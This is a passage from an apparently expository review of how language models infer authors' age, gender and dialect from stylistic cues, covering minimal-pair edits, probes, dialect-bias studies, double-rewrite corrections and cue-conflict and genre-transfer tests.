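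For a linear classifier with fixed weights, masking the formal wording changes the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the setting is visible. If masking it changed a language model's log-odds only when the setting was hidden, the model would not be adding up fixed weights. It could still be combining cues flexibly, having learned how formality and setting interact, so the result would rule out only the simplest form of cue aggregation. Neither Harbison and Goel nor Bhandarkar and colleagues included a condition like this, which requires masking whole classes of words and so damages the text. Changing one cue in an otherwise intact text would do much less damage.

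## Editing one cue at a time

An experimenter can change only one feature of a text, rather than masking a whole class of words, and ask the model the same question about both versions. Linguists call two such versions a minimal pair. The edit is counterfactual because it shows how the model would have judged the author if the same message had contained, say, an emoji or no slang.

The result is a shift in log-odds:

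Δ = log-odds(edited text) − log-odds(original text)

For a linear classifier, the shift in log-odds is the weight of the cue added or removed. Cutting the example from the 17-year-old's exam answer would lower the invented total from 0.9 to 0.5, and the probability of "17" from 71% to 62%. Log-odds are a better scale than probabilities here because the same edit changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. A shift of +0.4 raises 50% to 60%, but 95% only to 97%.

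As with masking, experimenters need a control, here a set of random edits that should not matter. If editing the cue shifts the model's output clearly more than these edits typically do, the model uses the cue.

Editing one cue at a time measures cue utilization. It doesn't measure validity, since we would need texts by people whose gender we know to find out whether women really use more emojis. It also doesn't show how the model combines cues. An emoji could shift the answer because it has a weight in a sum, or because it changes the model's estimate of who is writing.

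### Ten kinds of edit

The blog post *What gives you away* reports an experiment of this kind on messages to chatbots. The main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The experimenter used five probes to measure the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood. Each probe was a small classifier that read one attribute from the model's internal activations. The method followed one that other researchers had published in 2024.

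The experiment started from 48 neutral messages on ordinary topics such as travel, cooking and tech support. Some edits added an emoji, slang, emotional language, a price word such as "cheapest" or "five-star", or a direct statement about the user. Others made the grammar more complex, worsened the spelling or punctuation, swapped in synonyms, expanded contractions, or changed American spelling to British. These ten types of edit produced 520 minimal pairs.

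Emojis had the largest effect on gender, moving the log-odds by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for random edits. The post reports most results as z-scores, which express a shift relative to the variation that random edits produce. For gender, emojis scored 23.4, direct statements 14.2, emotional language 11.8, slang 8.9 and degraded spelling or punctuation 7.0. For education, complex grammar scored highest at 7.2, followed by direct statements at 6.8.

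On average, an emoji counted for more than a direct statement, but statements that reveal little about gender, such as how long the user has worked, would pull down the average for statements. The phrase "as a mum of three" moved the log-odds by about 2.75, more than four times the average for an emoji.

British spelling and expanded contractions barely changed the probes' estimates of any of the five attributes. This suggests that the probes don't respond to just any visible change, since British spelling is evidence of nationality and gives little reason to change an estimate of age or gender.

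The post also counts how often an edit changed the predicted category. An emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. The effect was 89% as large when the emoji was in the middle of the message, so it didn't depend on the emoji coming last. Luxury words changed the socioeconomic category in 6 of 10 pairs, and budget words in only 1 of 16. The post suggests that training data might explain this asymmetry, but the starting point might too. If neutral messages are already near the boundary with the higher category, an upward shift will change the category more often than an equal downward shift.

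The starting point can strongly affect the probe's estimate of gender. The probe gave a neutral message a 94% probability of coming from a man, which is a log-odds of 2.75. Adding "as a dad of three" raised the log-odds to 5.5. Adding "as a mum of three" lowered it by the same amount, to 0, which still left an even chance that the writer was a man.

A commenter asked whether this male default came from the probe or the model. The experimenter replied that the probe's training data had equal numbers of men and women, and that the model guessed "male" 78% of the time when asked outright after a neutral message. In the same follow-up, the probe favored male more strongly, at 85%. Even with balanced training data, a probe can still be biased on short messages unlike those it learned from. But a constant bias cancels out when we subtract one log-odds from another, so we have good reason to trust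 the shifts more than the levels.

The experimenter then trained new probes on three larger models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and repeated all 520 edits. Across the 50 combinations of edit and attribute, the rank correlations with the original model were 0.91, 0.88 and 0.92. Effect sizes varied more. The emoji's z-score for gender was 22.4 in Gemma but below 10 in the other two. The four models, which come from three developers, have therefore learned similar associations, as four linear classifiers trained on similar texts would.

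The last experiment tested whether the gender estimate affects what the model writes. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the probe gave an 88% probability of male. Adding one emoji changed the estimate to 90% female, and the model wrote more about anxiety and reassurance. The experimenter then kept the emoji but steered the model toward "male" by shifting its internal activations during processing along the direction that the probe reads. The probe now gave 99.8% male, and the emphasis on anxiety disappeared.

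This suggests that the emoji affected the reply through something like a gender estimate, not only through a direct link between emojis and a reassuring tone. The post acknowledges that this is a single example. An estimate of one trait is also much less than a person model, and a weighted sum of cues could produce it.

### "My husband and I"

The probe seems to have made a plain mistake with "My husband and I", giving it a 97% probability of coming from a man, higher than for "My wife and I" (95%) or a neutral message (94%).

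A person model should have lowered the log-odds of "male" after "my husband", because most people with husbands are women. Suppose 98% of them are, and 98% of people with wives are men. If the sample has equally many of each, mentioning a husband should lower the log-odds by about 3.9, and mentioning a wife should raise them by the same amount. Starting from the male default of 2.75, "my husband" should still leave about a 76% probability that the author is a woman. "Husband" should be 7.8 below "wife" in log-odds, but the probe put it slightly above.

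The result doesn't look like competent cue aggregation either. A linear classifier trained on texts by known men and women would learn that "husband" is a strong sign of a female author. More likely, the model or the probe partly confuses the gender of a person in the text with the author's. The experimenter found the same tendency with "sister", "brother" and gendered names.

The figures of 94%, 95% and 97% each come from a single phrase, so their order might be an accident of wording. In a follow-up, the experimenter found that "My husband and I" consistently came out more male than "My wife and I", by about 0.56 in log-odds. That is well above the average shift from random edits, but the post doesn't give the number of sentences compared. "I have a husband" came out female, so the mistake depends on the phrasing. The experimenter doubts that larger models would make it.

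A useful test would compare "my husband and I", "my wife and I", "I have a husband" and "I have a wife". For a linear classifier that counts words, replacing "wife" with "husband" must shift the log-odds by the same amount in both sentence patterns. If the swap shifted the prediction toward "male" in one pattern and "female" in the other, fixed word weights could not explain the result. The post gives no figure for "I have a wife", so the comparison is incomplete. The test would also need many sentences of each pattern, and larger models.

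### Swapping dialects

Editing experiments on judgments of people are much older than language models. Sociolinguists introduced the matched-guise technique in 1960. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' traits. In the strictest version, the same person speaks in both recordings, so differences in the ratings can't come from differences between speakers' voices.

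Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, brought the technique to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. One tweet says of bad dreams that "they be feelin too real", and its translation says that "they feel too real". The researchers put each version into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives coming next. For each adjective, they averaged this quantity over all the pairs:

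log [P(adjective | dialect version) / P(adjective | standard version)]

The study tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and included a version with unmatched tweets. The adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect were nearly all negative, such as "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant". This is a clear case of utilization without validity, since speaking a dialect is no evidence that someone is dirty.

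A dialect swap changes many features at once, so it isn't a minimal pair. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) also tests eight features one at a time on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. Its measure, stereotype strength, is the average score of adjectives from a 1933 survey of stereotypes about African Americans, minus the average score of other adjectives. All eight features raised it. Replacing "she's usually drinking" with "she be drinking" raised it by 0.111, while replacing "she sings" with "she sing" raised it by only 0.013.

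Two controls show that the models weren't just reacting to non-standard English. An invented error that isn't part of the dialect, "he am going", had no detectable effect (−0.005). Randomly garbled tweets had a stereotype strength of 0.048, compared with 0.097 for the real dialect, although the garbled text was much harder for the models to predict.

Hofmann and colleagues also varied how many dialect features a sentence contained. Stereotype strength was 0.029 with one feature and 0.069 with three or more. A weighted sum should keep growing as features accumulate, whereas a judgment based on an estimate of the author should level off, because once it is clear that the author speaks the dialect, another feature adds little information. The effect grew 2.4-fold while the number of features at least tripled. That might be the start of leveling off, but two points are too few to tell, and the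 sentences differed in other ways. Adding the features to the same sentence one by one would be a better test.

The models' associations were very different when the prompt named race instead of implying it through dialect. GPT-4's strongest associations with Black people were then all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". If a model had inferred from the dialect only that the author was Black, and judged the author accordingly, the results of the two tests should have matched. Hofmann and colleagues argue that training on human feedback taught the models to hide their prejudice when race is explicit.

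Later studies complicate this contrast. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven German dialects with standard German versions. Ten models associated the dialect writers with traits such as being uneducated, and the bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it only included the text. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) also found that naming African American English made ratings of the tweets more biased. Both studies named a dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues named a race, and training may have made models more careful about race.

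Kondapally and colleagues' main finding was that the gap between dialects widened when a model rated both versions of a tweet side by side instead of separately. A side-by-side prompt shows the model what the experimenter changed, so its answer may reflect the contrast more than the cue's usual influence. Editing experiments should therefore put the two versions in a minimal pair into separate prompts.

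*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) added Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English to the comparison. Abdullah and Orji asked ten open models to judge tenants, neighbors and roommates from 260 sentences, each written in four varieties. Pidgin raised the probability of negative adjectives on average, and Nigerian Standard English lowered it. A model that inferred only the writer's nationality would have shifted its judgments in the same direction for both.

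Their study also shows why both a baseline and opposite answers are worth including. As a baseline, they replaced the dialect sentences with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. The dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effects of these preferences. For roommates, Pidgin raised the score for "loud" by 0.349 and for "quiet" by 0.327. The log-odds of "loud" against "quiet" rose by only 0.022, so most of the apparent effect was a rise in the scores for both adjectives rather than a judgment that the person was louder.

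Abdullah and Orji connect such effects to how unfamiliar a variety is to the models. Varieties whose text was harder to predict showed a larger rise in negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. But this correlation rests on four data points, one per variety, and Hofmann and colleagues' garbled tweets had a weaker effect than real dialect even though they were harder to predict.

### When a rewrite changes more than its target

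A short program can add an emoji or change "color" to "colour" without changing anything else. Making a message more formal requires rewriting it, and experimenters usually use a language model for this. The model may also correct typos or shorten the text, and the measured effect of formality will then include the effects of those changes.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had language models polish texts that people had written. The meaning hardly changed, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%. A rewrite can therefore change other cues to the author even when a check shows that it has kept the meaning.

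Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. They developed the method for reward models, programs that score a chatbot's responses, but it works the same way for the log-odds of a trait:

1. Take a text that contains the cue and have a language model rewrite it without the cue.
2. Have the same model rewrite the result, putting the cue back.
3. Subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second.
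4. For texts that lack the cue, add it first and then remove it, again subtracting the version without the cue from the version with it.
5. Average the differences over many texts.

Suppose we want to know how much slang raises the log-odds that an author is a teenager, and the rewriting model always fixes typos along the way. Some invented numbers show what happens:

| Version | Slang | Typos | Log-odds of "teenager" |
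|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | 1.5 |
| First rewrite | no | no | 0.4 |
| Second rewrite | yes | no | 1.0 |

The first rewrite removes the typos as well as the slang, so the 1.1 difference between it and the original combines both effects. The two rewrites differ only in slang, and comparing them gives slang an effect of 0.6. The other 0.5 came from the typos.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. One review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. With a single rewrite, the vowel would appear to have lowered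 the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Over the whole data set, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The proof that the method works on average assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the rewriting model must be as likely to fix typos when it adds slang as when it removes slang. The proof also assumes that the unwanted changes add their own effect to the score without altering the effect of the target cue or of anything the rewrite leaves alone.

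The second assumption is awkward here because we are partly trying to find out whether cues simply add. A person model might treat slang with typos as a sign of a teenager in a hurry, and slang in clean prose as an adult's joke. The double rewrite would then measure the effect of slang in tidied-up texts, which could be quite different from its effect in the originals. The method can still detect interactions between slang and features that the rewriting model leaves alone, such as the topic.

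*VoirDire* (2026) screens its edits, accepting a rewritten text only if it meets preset constraints, such as limits on length and on overlap with the original wording. Its prompt for shortening reviews requires the rewriting model to keep every fact, number, name and claim. Screening doesn't require the effects of cues to be additive, but it catches only the changes that someone thought to check for. It can be combined with a second rewrite to correct for what the screening missed.

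### Comparing the shifts with a classifier's weights

With clean edits, an experimenter can compare a language model with a linear classifier trained on texts by authors whose traits are known. The experimenter makes the same edits for both systems, averages the shifts in each system's predictions for each type of edit, and correlates the two sets of averages. The classifier's shifts follow directly from its weights.

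*What gives you away* offers a rough benchmark for a high correlation, since its four language models correlated with one another at about 0.9. A linear classifier that reached the same figure would predict Llama's sensitivities about as well as another language model does. The test needs many types of edit, because with only ten, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95.

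High agreement would mean that the model weights cues roughly as the labeled texts justify. Weak-cue aggregation predicts this, but so does a good person model, which would also rely most on the most valid cues, so high agreement would be weak evidence for either explanation.

Low agreement would show that the model relies on different cues or weights them differently. It could be relying on stereotypes, or it could have learned from a different population than the classifier. The classifier's weights can also mislead, because when two cues usually occur together, training may give most of the weight to one of them. Low agreement would not point to a person model either, since mistakes like "my husband and I" would also lower the correlation.

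The averages also don't show how much the effect of one edit varies from text to text, which is the most useful information. Suppose that in one model, slang raises the log-odds of "teenager" by 0.6 in every message. In another, it raises them by 1.1 in half the messages and 0.1 in the other half. Both models have an average shift of 0.6 and would agree equally well with the classifier, but only the first behaves as though slang had a fixed weight.

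*What gives you away* contains a hint of such variation. In the turbulence example, one emoji took the probe from 88% male to 90% female, a shift of about 4.2 in log-odds, while the average for an emoji was 0.62. But different emojis could have different weights, and the experimenter may have picked the example for its large effect. A proper test would add the same emoji to every message and compare the spread of the shifts with the spread from random edits. If the emoji's effect varied much more than the effect of random edits, fixed weights could not explain the variation, though a flexible cue combiner still could.

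## Texts whose style misleads about the author

In a cue conflict, the usual cue contradicts what is known to be true of the author, as the formal vocabulary does in the 17-year-old's exam answer. A weighted sum will tend to follow the cue. A person model can do better, but only if it accounts for why the cue is misleading.

### Why ordinary data contain few such texts

A valid cue usually agrees with the truth, so conflicts between the two are rare. In the earlier example, 10% of teenagers' messages to friends were formal, so a random sample of 1,000 messages, half of them by teenagers, would include about 50 formal messages by teenagers. A model that gets all 50 wrong loses only five percentage points of accuracy.

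Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, used an online game to count real authors whose style misleads readers. Players guessed the sex and age of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets each. For 32 of the users, most players guessed the wrong sex, and a word-counting classifier was also wrong about 21 of those. One 16-year-old boy posted hearts and "loveyou", and 77% of 181 players took him for a girl. He mostly talked with female friends on Twitter, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that he may have adapted his style to theirs.

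The players couldn't have worked this out, because the game hid the names of the people he was writing to. Even a player with an excellent model of the author can't allow for an unknown audience. Natural exceptions are therefore poor test cases unless the experimenter knows the situation and can reveal it. Labeling errors are also overrepresented among them, since a wrong label can make an ordinary text look like an exception.

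Chatbots now produce many texts whose style misleads readers about the author. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on people's original writing, then tested them on versions that language models had polished. The classifiers guessed "older" more often after the polishing, and their F1 score for age group (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from .351 to .260, close to the .244 for random guessing. An experimenter could give a language model such texts with and without a note that the author had used a chatbot to polish them. But a strong model might detect the polish without the note, which would shrink the difference between the two conditions.

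### How a situation explains a style away

Explaining away is reasoning in which evidence for one cause of an effect weakens the case for another. If the grass is wet and we learn that the sprinkler was on, we have less reason to think it rained. Similarly, formal prose can come from the writer's age or from the occasion.

An earlier example assumed that adults and teenagers write equally formally on exams. Here is a version in which a small difference remains:

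| Situation | Formal prose, adults | Formal prose, teenagers | Evidence for "adult" (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to a friend | 40% | 10% | log(0.40 / 0.10) = 1.39 |
| Writing to a teacher | 85% | 80% | log(0.85 / 0.80) = 0.06 |

Let F mean that the text is formal and s be the situation. With A for adult and T for teenager, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(A | F, s) / P(T | F, s)] = log [P(A | s) / P(T | s)] + log [P(F | A, s) / P(F | T, s)]

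The first term on the right is the evidence about age from the situation alone, since more teenagers than adults take school exams. The second is the evidence added by the formality, which falls from 1.39 to 0.06. If adults and teenagers are equally common in both situations, a formal message to a friend has an 80% chance of coming from an adult, and a formal exam answer about 52%. A classifier that learned its weights from messages to friends would give 80% for both.

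Giving the classifier an extra cue for "this is an exam" doesn't solve the problem, because that cue also has a fixed weight and moves formal and casual exam answers by the same amount. It can capture how an exam changes the overall odds, but not how it changes the strength of style as evidence. In the example, casual prose raises the log-odds of "teenager" by 0.41 in a message and 0.29 on an exam. Switching from casual to formal prose should raise the log-odds of "adult" by about 1.8 in a message but only 0.35 on an exam. With fixed weights, the two increases must be equal.

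Since a flexible cue combiner could learn both increases from labeled exams and messages, the test should use a situation that is unlikely to appear in the model's training data. For example, the prompt could say that some friends have agreed to fine anyone who uses slang or contractions in their group chat. Formal prose in that chat is then weak evidence of age. In a control prompt, the friends could instead fine anyone who replies late, which gives nobody a reason to write formally. A person model should give the formality less weight only under the first rule, while a combiner that has learned separate weights for exams and messages should respond to both rules in the same way. It's hard to be sure that a rule is new to a model trained on much of the internet, so an experimenter would want to test many different rules.

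### Evidence that models take the situation into account

Most language models can explain away when a problem spells out the causes. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) tested 30 models on problems with two possible causes of one effect, and 27 of them lowered their estimate of one cause when told that the other was present. People given the same problems showed almost no such effect. Reading an anonymous text is harder because nobody tells the model that the occasion for writing may have caused the style.

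Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, came closer to the case of authors, using short dialogues in which a speaker gives a number either exactly or roughly. In one, Jamie says a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500", either to an insurance agent or to a friend who is vaguely thinking of buying one. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the speaker on traits such as competence and likeability, and Mühlenbernd compared their ratings with 371 people's.

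People rated exact speakers as more competent than approximate ones, and the gap was larger for the insurance claim. Their ratings of four other traits followed the same pattern. All three models matched the direction of all five interactions, which they could not have done by giving "about" a fixed weight. But they often got the size wrong. Across ten effects, Gemini's average error was 148% of the human effect, and Claude's was 54%. When Mühlenbernd told the models to consider what the speaker might know and want, these errors fell to 85% and 31%, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 40%.

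Two models improved, as we'd expect if they can reason about speakers but don't always do so unprompted. Still, insurance claims and chats with friends are familiar situations, so a flexible cue combiner could have learned these interactions. The speakers were also invented, so there were no true answers to check against, and the experiment measured agreement with human impressions instead.

### Three exam answers

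Lee's study gives the writers' real ages and genders, but it has only three texts. One is the 17-year-old boy's answer. In another, a 28-year-old woman said happiness comes from within and listed a roof, a car and a phone among her reasons for being happy. In the third, a 45-year-old man wrote that happiness is having no worries and having season tickets to his favorite hockey team. Lee describes the set as counter-stereotypical by design, since the youngest writer's answer is the most formal and the oldest writer's is the most casual.

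The study ran 1,081 sessions in July 2026 under six conditions. In four, the models matched the texts to the labels "17M", "28F" and "45M". Depending on the condition, they received no background, a note that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", a note that the answers came from a written survey, or an instruction to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience. In the fifth condition, the models gave a probability for each label, and in the sixth they estimated ages without seeing any labels.

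| Model | No background | Exam note | Audience instruction | 17-year-old's age, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 69% | 100% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 61% | 89% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 54% | 84% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 33% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 22% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 21% | 18% | 0% |

The first three results columns give accuracy over all three texts, where random matching would score 33%. In the last column, which covers only the boy's text, an estimate was correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

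The labels may explain much of Fable 5's 94% accuracy. Each label belonged to exactly one text, so a model that placed the two adults correctly could label the teenager by elimination. The counts imply that Fable 5 labeled the hockey fan correctly in all 36 sessions without background, and that its only mistake, made three times, was to swap the other two writers. The labels also included gender, so a model that guessed which text was by the woman had only two men left to tell apart, one of whom wanted season tickets. A weighted sum of topic cues could do all of this.

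Without the labels, Fable 5's accuracy on the boy's text fell from 92% to 26%, and three models never guessed within three years of his age. Lee concludes that success at matching did not reflect a stable estimate of the writer's age. That seems right, but the open-ended test is harsh. An anonymous paragraph about happiness could be by anyone, so a sensible reader might guess 21, which the scoring treats as being as wrong as 45.

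The exam note gives a reason for the boy's formality, so explaining away seems to predict that it would help. It didn't detectably help any model, and Fable 5 did 25 points worse with it. Every session had one writer of each age, so the note could only change the model's predictions of how each would write, not how common each age was.

Lee suggests that Fable 5 may have read the note as a claim about the people taking the exam, but did not test this. Fable 5 may instead have attributed the style to the exam. With no background, a stiff paragraph that defines its topic and gives an example looks like schoolwork, which points to the youngest writer. If all three writers are known to be students taking the same exam, that style no longer singles anyone out. A person model could therefore lose accuracy here for good reasons, so the result isn't clear evidence for or against one.

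The probability condition could have helped, because it gives something close to log-odds. With no background, Fable 5's first choice was right 99% of the time, but the model assigned the true label an average probability of only 59%. Repeating this condition with the exam note would show which texts the note affected and by how much.

Telling models that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. Fable 5 rose from 94% to 100%, but it started too high to show a clear improvement. The three weakest models showed no detectable change. Perhaps the stronger models can account for the audience but sometimes need a reminder. Similarly, Mühlenbernd's prompt about knowledge and motives helped two of his three models.

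But a model could also treat the instruction as a hint that the obvious matching is wrong, and change its answer without reasoning about audiences. A control set of ordinary texts, in which the formal answer really is by an adult, would separate these explanations, because a model that was only reversing its first guess would do worse on them after the instruction.

Three texts are enough to show that several recent models make this mistake consistently, and that a sentence in the prompt can change how often some of them make it. But they are too few to estimate how often models misjudge teenagers who write formally. The 1,081 sessions make us more certain about how the models treat these texts, but they don't add more writers. We also don't know whether formality caused the errors, because the answers differ in topic, length, mood and the writer's gender as well. The study has no human baseline,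 so we don't know whether people would have done better.

A larger version could collect an exam answer and a message to a friend from each of several hundred people of known age. A fixed-weight classifier should estimate higher ages from the exam answers than from the messages. A person model that accounts for the situation should give similar ages for both.

### When interests contradict a stated identity

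In another kind of cue conflict, the text states the truth about its author, but other cues suggest something else. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built conversations in which a user tells a chatbot, for example, that he is a man, then spends six rounds asking about things that people associate with women, such as clothing design. They did the same for age, race and socioeconomic status, and tested three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

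A good person model should barely change its estimate of a user's gender when a user who says he is a man mentions stereotypically feminine interests. Suppose that 99% of users who say they are men are men, which is a log-odds of 4.6. Six independent interests would cancel that only if each were more than twice as common among women as among men. Some hobbies are that lopsided, but many stereotyped foods, drinks and character traits surely aren't. A person's interests also tend to go together, so six of them provide less evidence than six independent cues.

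Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on the users' introductions and applied them later in the conversations. With neutral topics, Llama's probe still gave the stated identity more than 90% of the time. When stereotypes conflicted with the stated identity, it gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. These stereotypes also affected Gemma for most groups. Its probe favored the stereotyped group over the stated one for users who said they were white or non-binary, and for those with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests.

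The models' answers were much less affected. When the user asked "What is my gender?" or asked about another trait, the models generally did not name the stereotyped group. For indirect requests, such as advice that depends on who the user is, only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and it did so for gender, in an extra 7.8% to 26.3% of answers.

The probes may have been picking up the topic of the conversation, so their readings don't establish that the stereotypes overwrote the model's estimate of the user. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) found that similar cues changed which movies a model recommended, and acknowledges that its design can't separate the effect of a topic from that of an identity. After a conversation about playground games, a model might suggest children's films without having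 estimated the user's age. Topic could also explain Gemma's indirect answers.

One check would be to attribute the same interests to someone else. If a man asks about clothing design for his sister, the topic is the same, but the question doesn't show his own interests. A probe that moved just as far toward "female" would be tracking the topic, or confusing the sister with the user, as the probe in the "my husband and I" example may have done.

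### Is it a mistake to trust a usually valid cue?

One objection to all cue-conflict experiments is that relying on a good cue is rational, and any judge will look foolish if the experimenter picks the exceptions. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) gives the example of a wine expert whose friend sometimes serves him an untypical bottle. The expert will be wrong about those bottles because he knows what wines from each region usually taste like.

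They tested the idea on 80 German students. On 50 of the usual, somewhat tricky general-knowledge questions, the students were 66.7% confident on average and 52.9% correct. The researchers then drew 25 West German cities at random and asked which city was larger in every possible pair. Average confidence was 70.8% and accuracy was 71.7%, so the overconfidence disappeared. It returned when the researchers selected city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones.

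The objection applies with some force to Lee's results without background. DeepSeek V4 was 88% confident and 23% correct, but the texts were chosen because their style misleads. A model could have an accurate picture of how people of different ages write and still get these three wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence might be quite reasonable on a random sample of exam answers, but nobody has checked.

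People also make this kind of mistake, although they presumably have models of one another. Psychologists call it the fundamental attribution error, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines as underestimating the influence of the situation and overestimating that of the person's disposition. In a 1967 experiment, readers of essays about Fidel Castro tended to think that the writers believed what they wrote, even when told that someone else had assigned the position. A reader's failure to allow for the situation is therefore weak evidence that the reader lacks a model of the author.

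The objection is weaker when the model has the information that should cancel the cue. A user's own statement of his gender is usually a better cue than his hobbies, so a model that gave the hobbies more weight would be weighing its evidence badly. Trusting formal prose is similarly reasonable until the model learns that the friends fine one another for slang. The experiment should measure how far the log-odds move when the model learns this, compared with how far they move when it learns the control rule. A judge can pass that test even if its first guess was wrong.

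To know how large the movement should be, an experimenter needs the real rates of formal prose in each situation, and can't estimate them from texts chosen because they mislead. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) discusses Brunswik's remedy of sampling materials at random from the judge's usual environment. Here, the experimenter would estimate the rates from a random sample of exam answers and messages, then use them to predict how a good judge would respond to the constructed conflicts.

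## Testing on new genres, topics and languages

A cue can weaken or even reverse in a new population or genre. A linear classifier still applies its old weights there, while a model of the author's mind should adjust if it can infer why people write differently.

To test this, an experimenter picks a source setting and a target setting and trains a linear classifier on labeled texts from each. Both classifiers and the language model then judge new texts from the target. Suppose the source is a blogging site, the target is a forum about schools, and the cue is the word "homework". These are invented figures:

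| Setting | Teenagers' posts with "homework" | Adults' posts with "homework" | Evidence for "teenager" (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 20% | 4% | log(0.20 / 0.04) = 1.61 |
| School forum | 10% | 30% | log(0.10 / 0.30) = −1.10 |

Teenagers on the blogs complain about their own homework, while most of the adults on the forum are parents worrying about their children's. If there are equal numbers of teenagers and adults, a classifier that learned from the blogs to use only mentions of homework is right 58% of the time on the blogs and 40% of the time on the forum, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on the forum learns the opposite rule and is right 60% of the time there.

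The second classifier shows how much evidence the target texts contain. If it also scored near 50%, a language model's failure on the forum would tell us little. We can put the comparison into one number, with all three accuracies measured on the target:

recovery = (language model − source classifier) / (target classifier − source classifier)

Recovery is 0 if the language model does no better than the old weights and 1 if it does as well as weights fitted to the new setting. A language model that scored 55% on the forum would have a recovery of 0.75. The ratio becomes unstable when the old and new weights score nearly the same, so the test needs a setting where the old weights do much worse. The experimenter should also report the language model's accuracy on the source, since a model that was right about 80% of bloggers and 60% of forum users has lost 20 percentage points even though its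 recovery is 1.

### How classifiers fared in new genres

PAN, a yearly series of competitions on analyzing texts, ran a test of this kind in 2016. Teams trained programs to predict the author's gender from tweets, and the organizers tested them on another type of social media text that the teams hadn't seen. According to a summary in *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* (Vanmassenhove, Moryossef and colleagues, 2019), the best scores were 62% for Dutch, 73% for Spanish and 76% for English. In other years, programs trained and tested on English tweets reached 80–85%. A later analysis of the 2016 task found that transfer worked only when the two types of text were similar.

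EVALITA, a similar campaign for Italian, used more distant genres in 2018: children's writing, tweets, YouTube, news and personal diaries. Accuracy ranged from 51% on YouTube to 64% on children's writing.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues won a Dutch competition on tweets, YouTube comments and news with a weighted vote of 25 neural networks. The vote was right 64.9% of the time when the networks had trained on the test genre and 56.3% when they had trained on the other two. A shortage of data can't explain the gap, because a version without outside data reached 66.6% accuracy on news after training on about 1,650 labeled news texts, but only 53.5% after training on about 34,700 tweets and YouTube comments.

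The team had also tried logistic regression with many sets of features, and the best set averaged 53.2% across genres. The winning system could combine cues flexibly but did only slightly better. Its training on tweets and YouTube comments helped little with news.

These results are old and come from programs that were tiny by current standards, but they show that changing genre is a severe test for systems that learn their weights from a single setting.

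### Shallow cues that survive the move

A system can also pass a transfer test with cues that happen to mean the same thing everywhere. In *Bleaching Text*, van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues (2018) built such a system to guess the gender of Twitter users in a language it had not been trained on. They replaced every word with abstract descriptions of its form. For example, "lunch!" was replaced by its length, its pattern of vowels and consonants, and a shape code for lowercase letters followed by punctuation. Other codes recorded how common a word was and whether the text contained emoji.

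They trained linear classifiers on 200 tweets per user in English, Dutch, French, Portuguese and Spanish, with equal numbers of men and women. Here are the average accuracies:

| Features | Trained on the same language | Trained on the other four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Words and letter sequences | 81% | 56% |
| Abstract forms | 69% | 64% |

The word-based classifier did better in the language it was trained on but lost 25 points in a new one, while the abstract classifier lost five. Most of the word-based classifier's remaining performance came from Spanish and Portuguese, which share many words. The abstract classifier's most useful features included emoji as a sign of a woman and question marks and quotation marks as signs of a man. These features don't amount to an understanding of the author, but they transfer much better than words do. The languages tested are closely related, though,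 and van der Goot and colleagues expected some features, such as the vowel patterns, to be meaningless in more distant ones.

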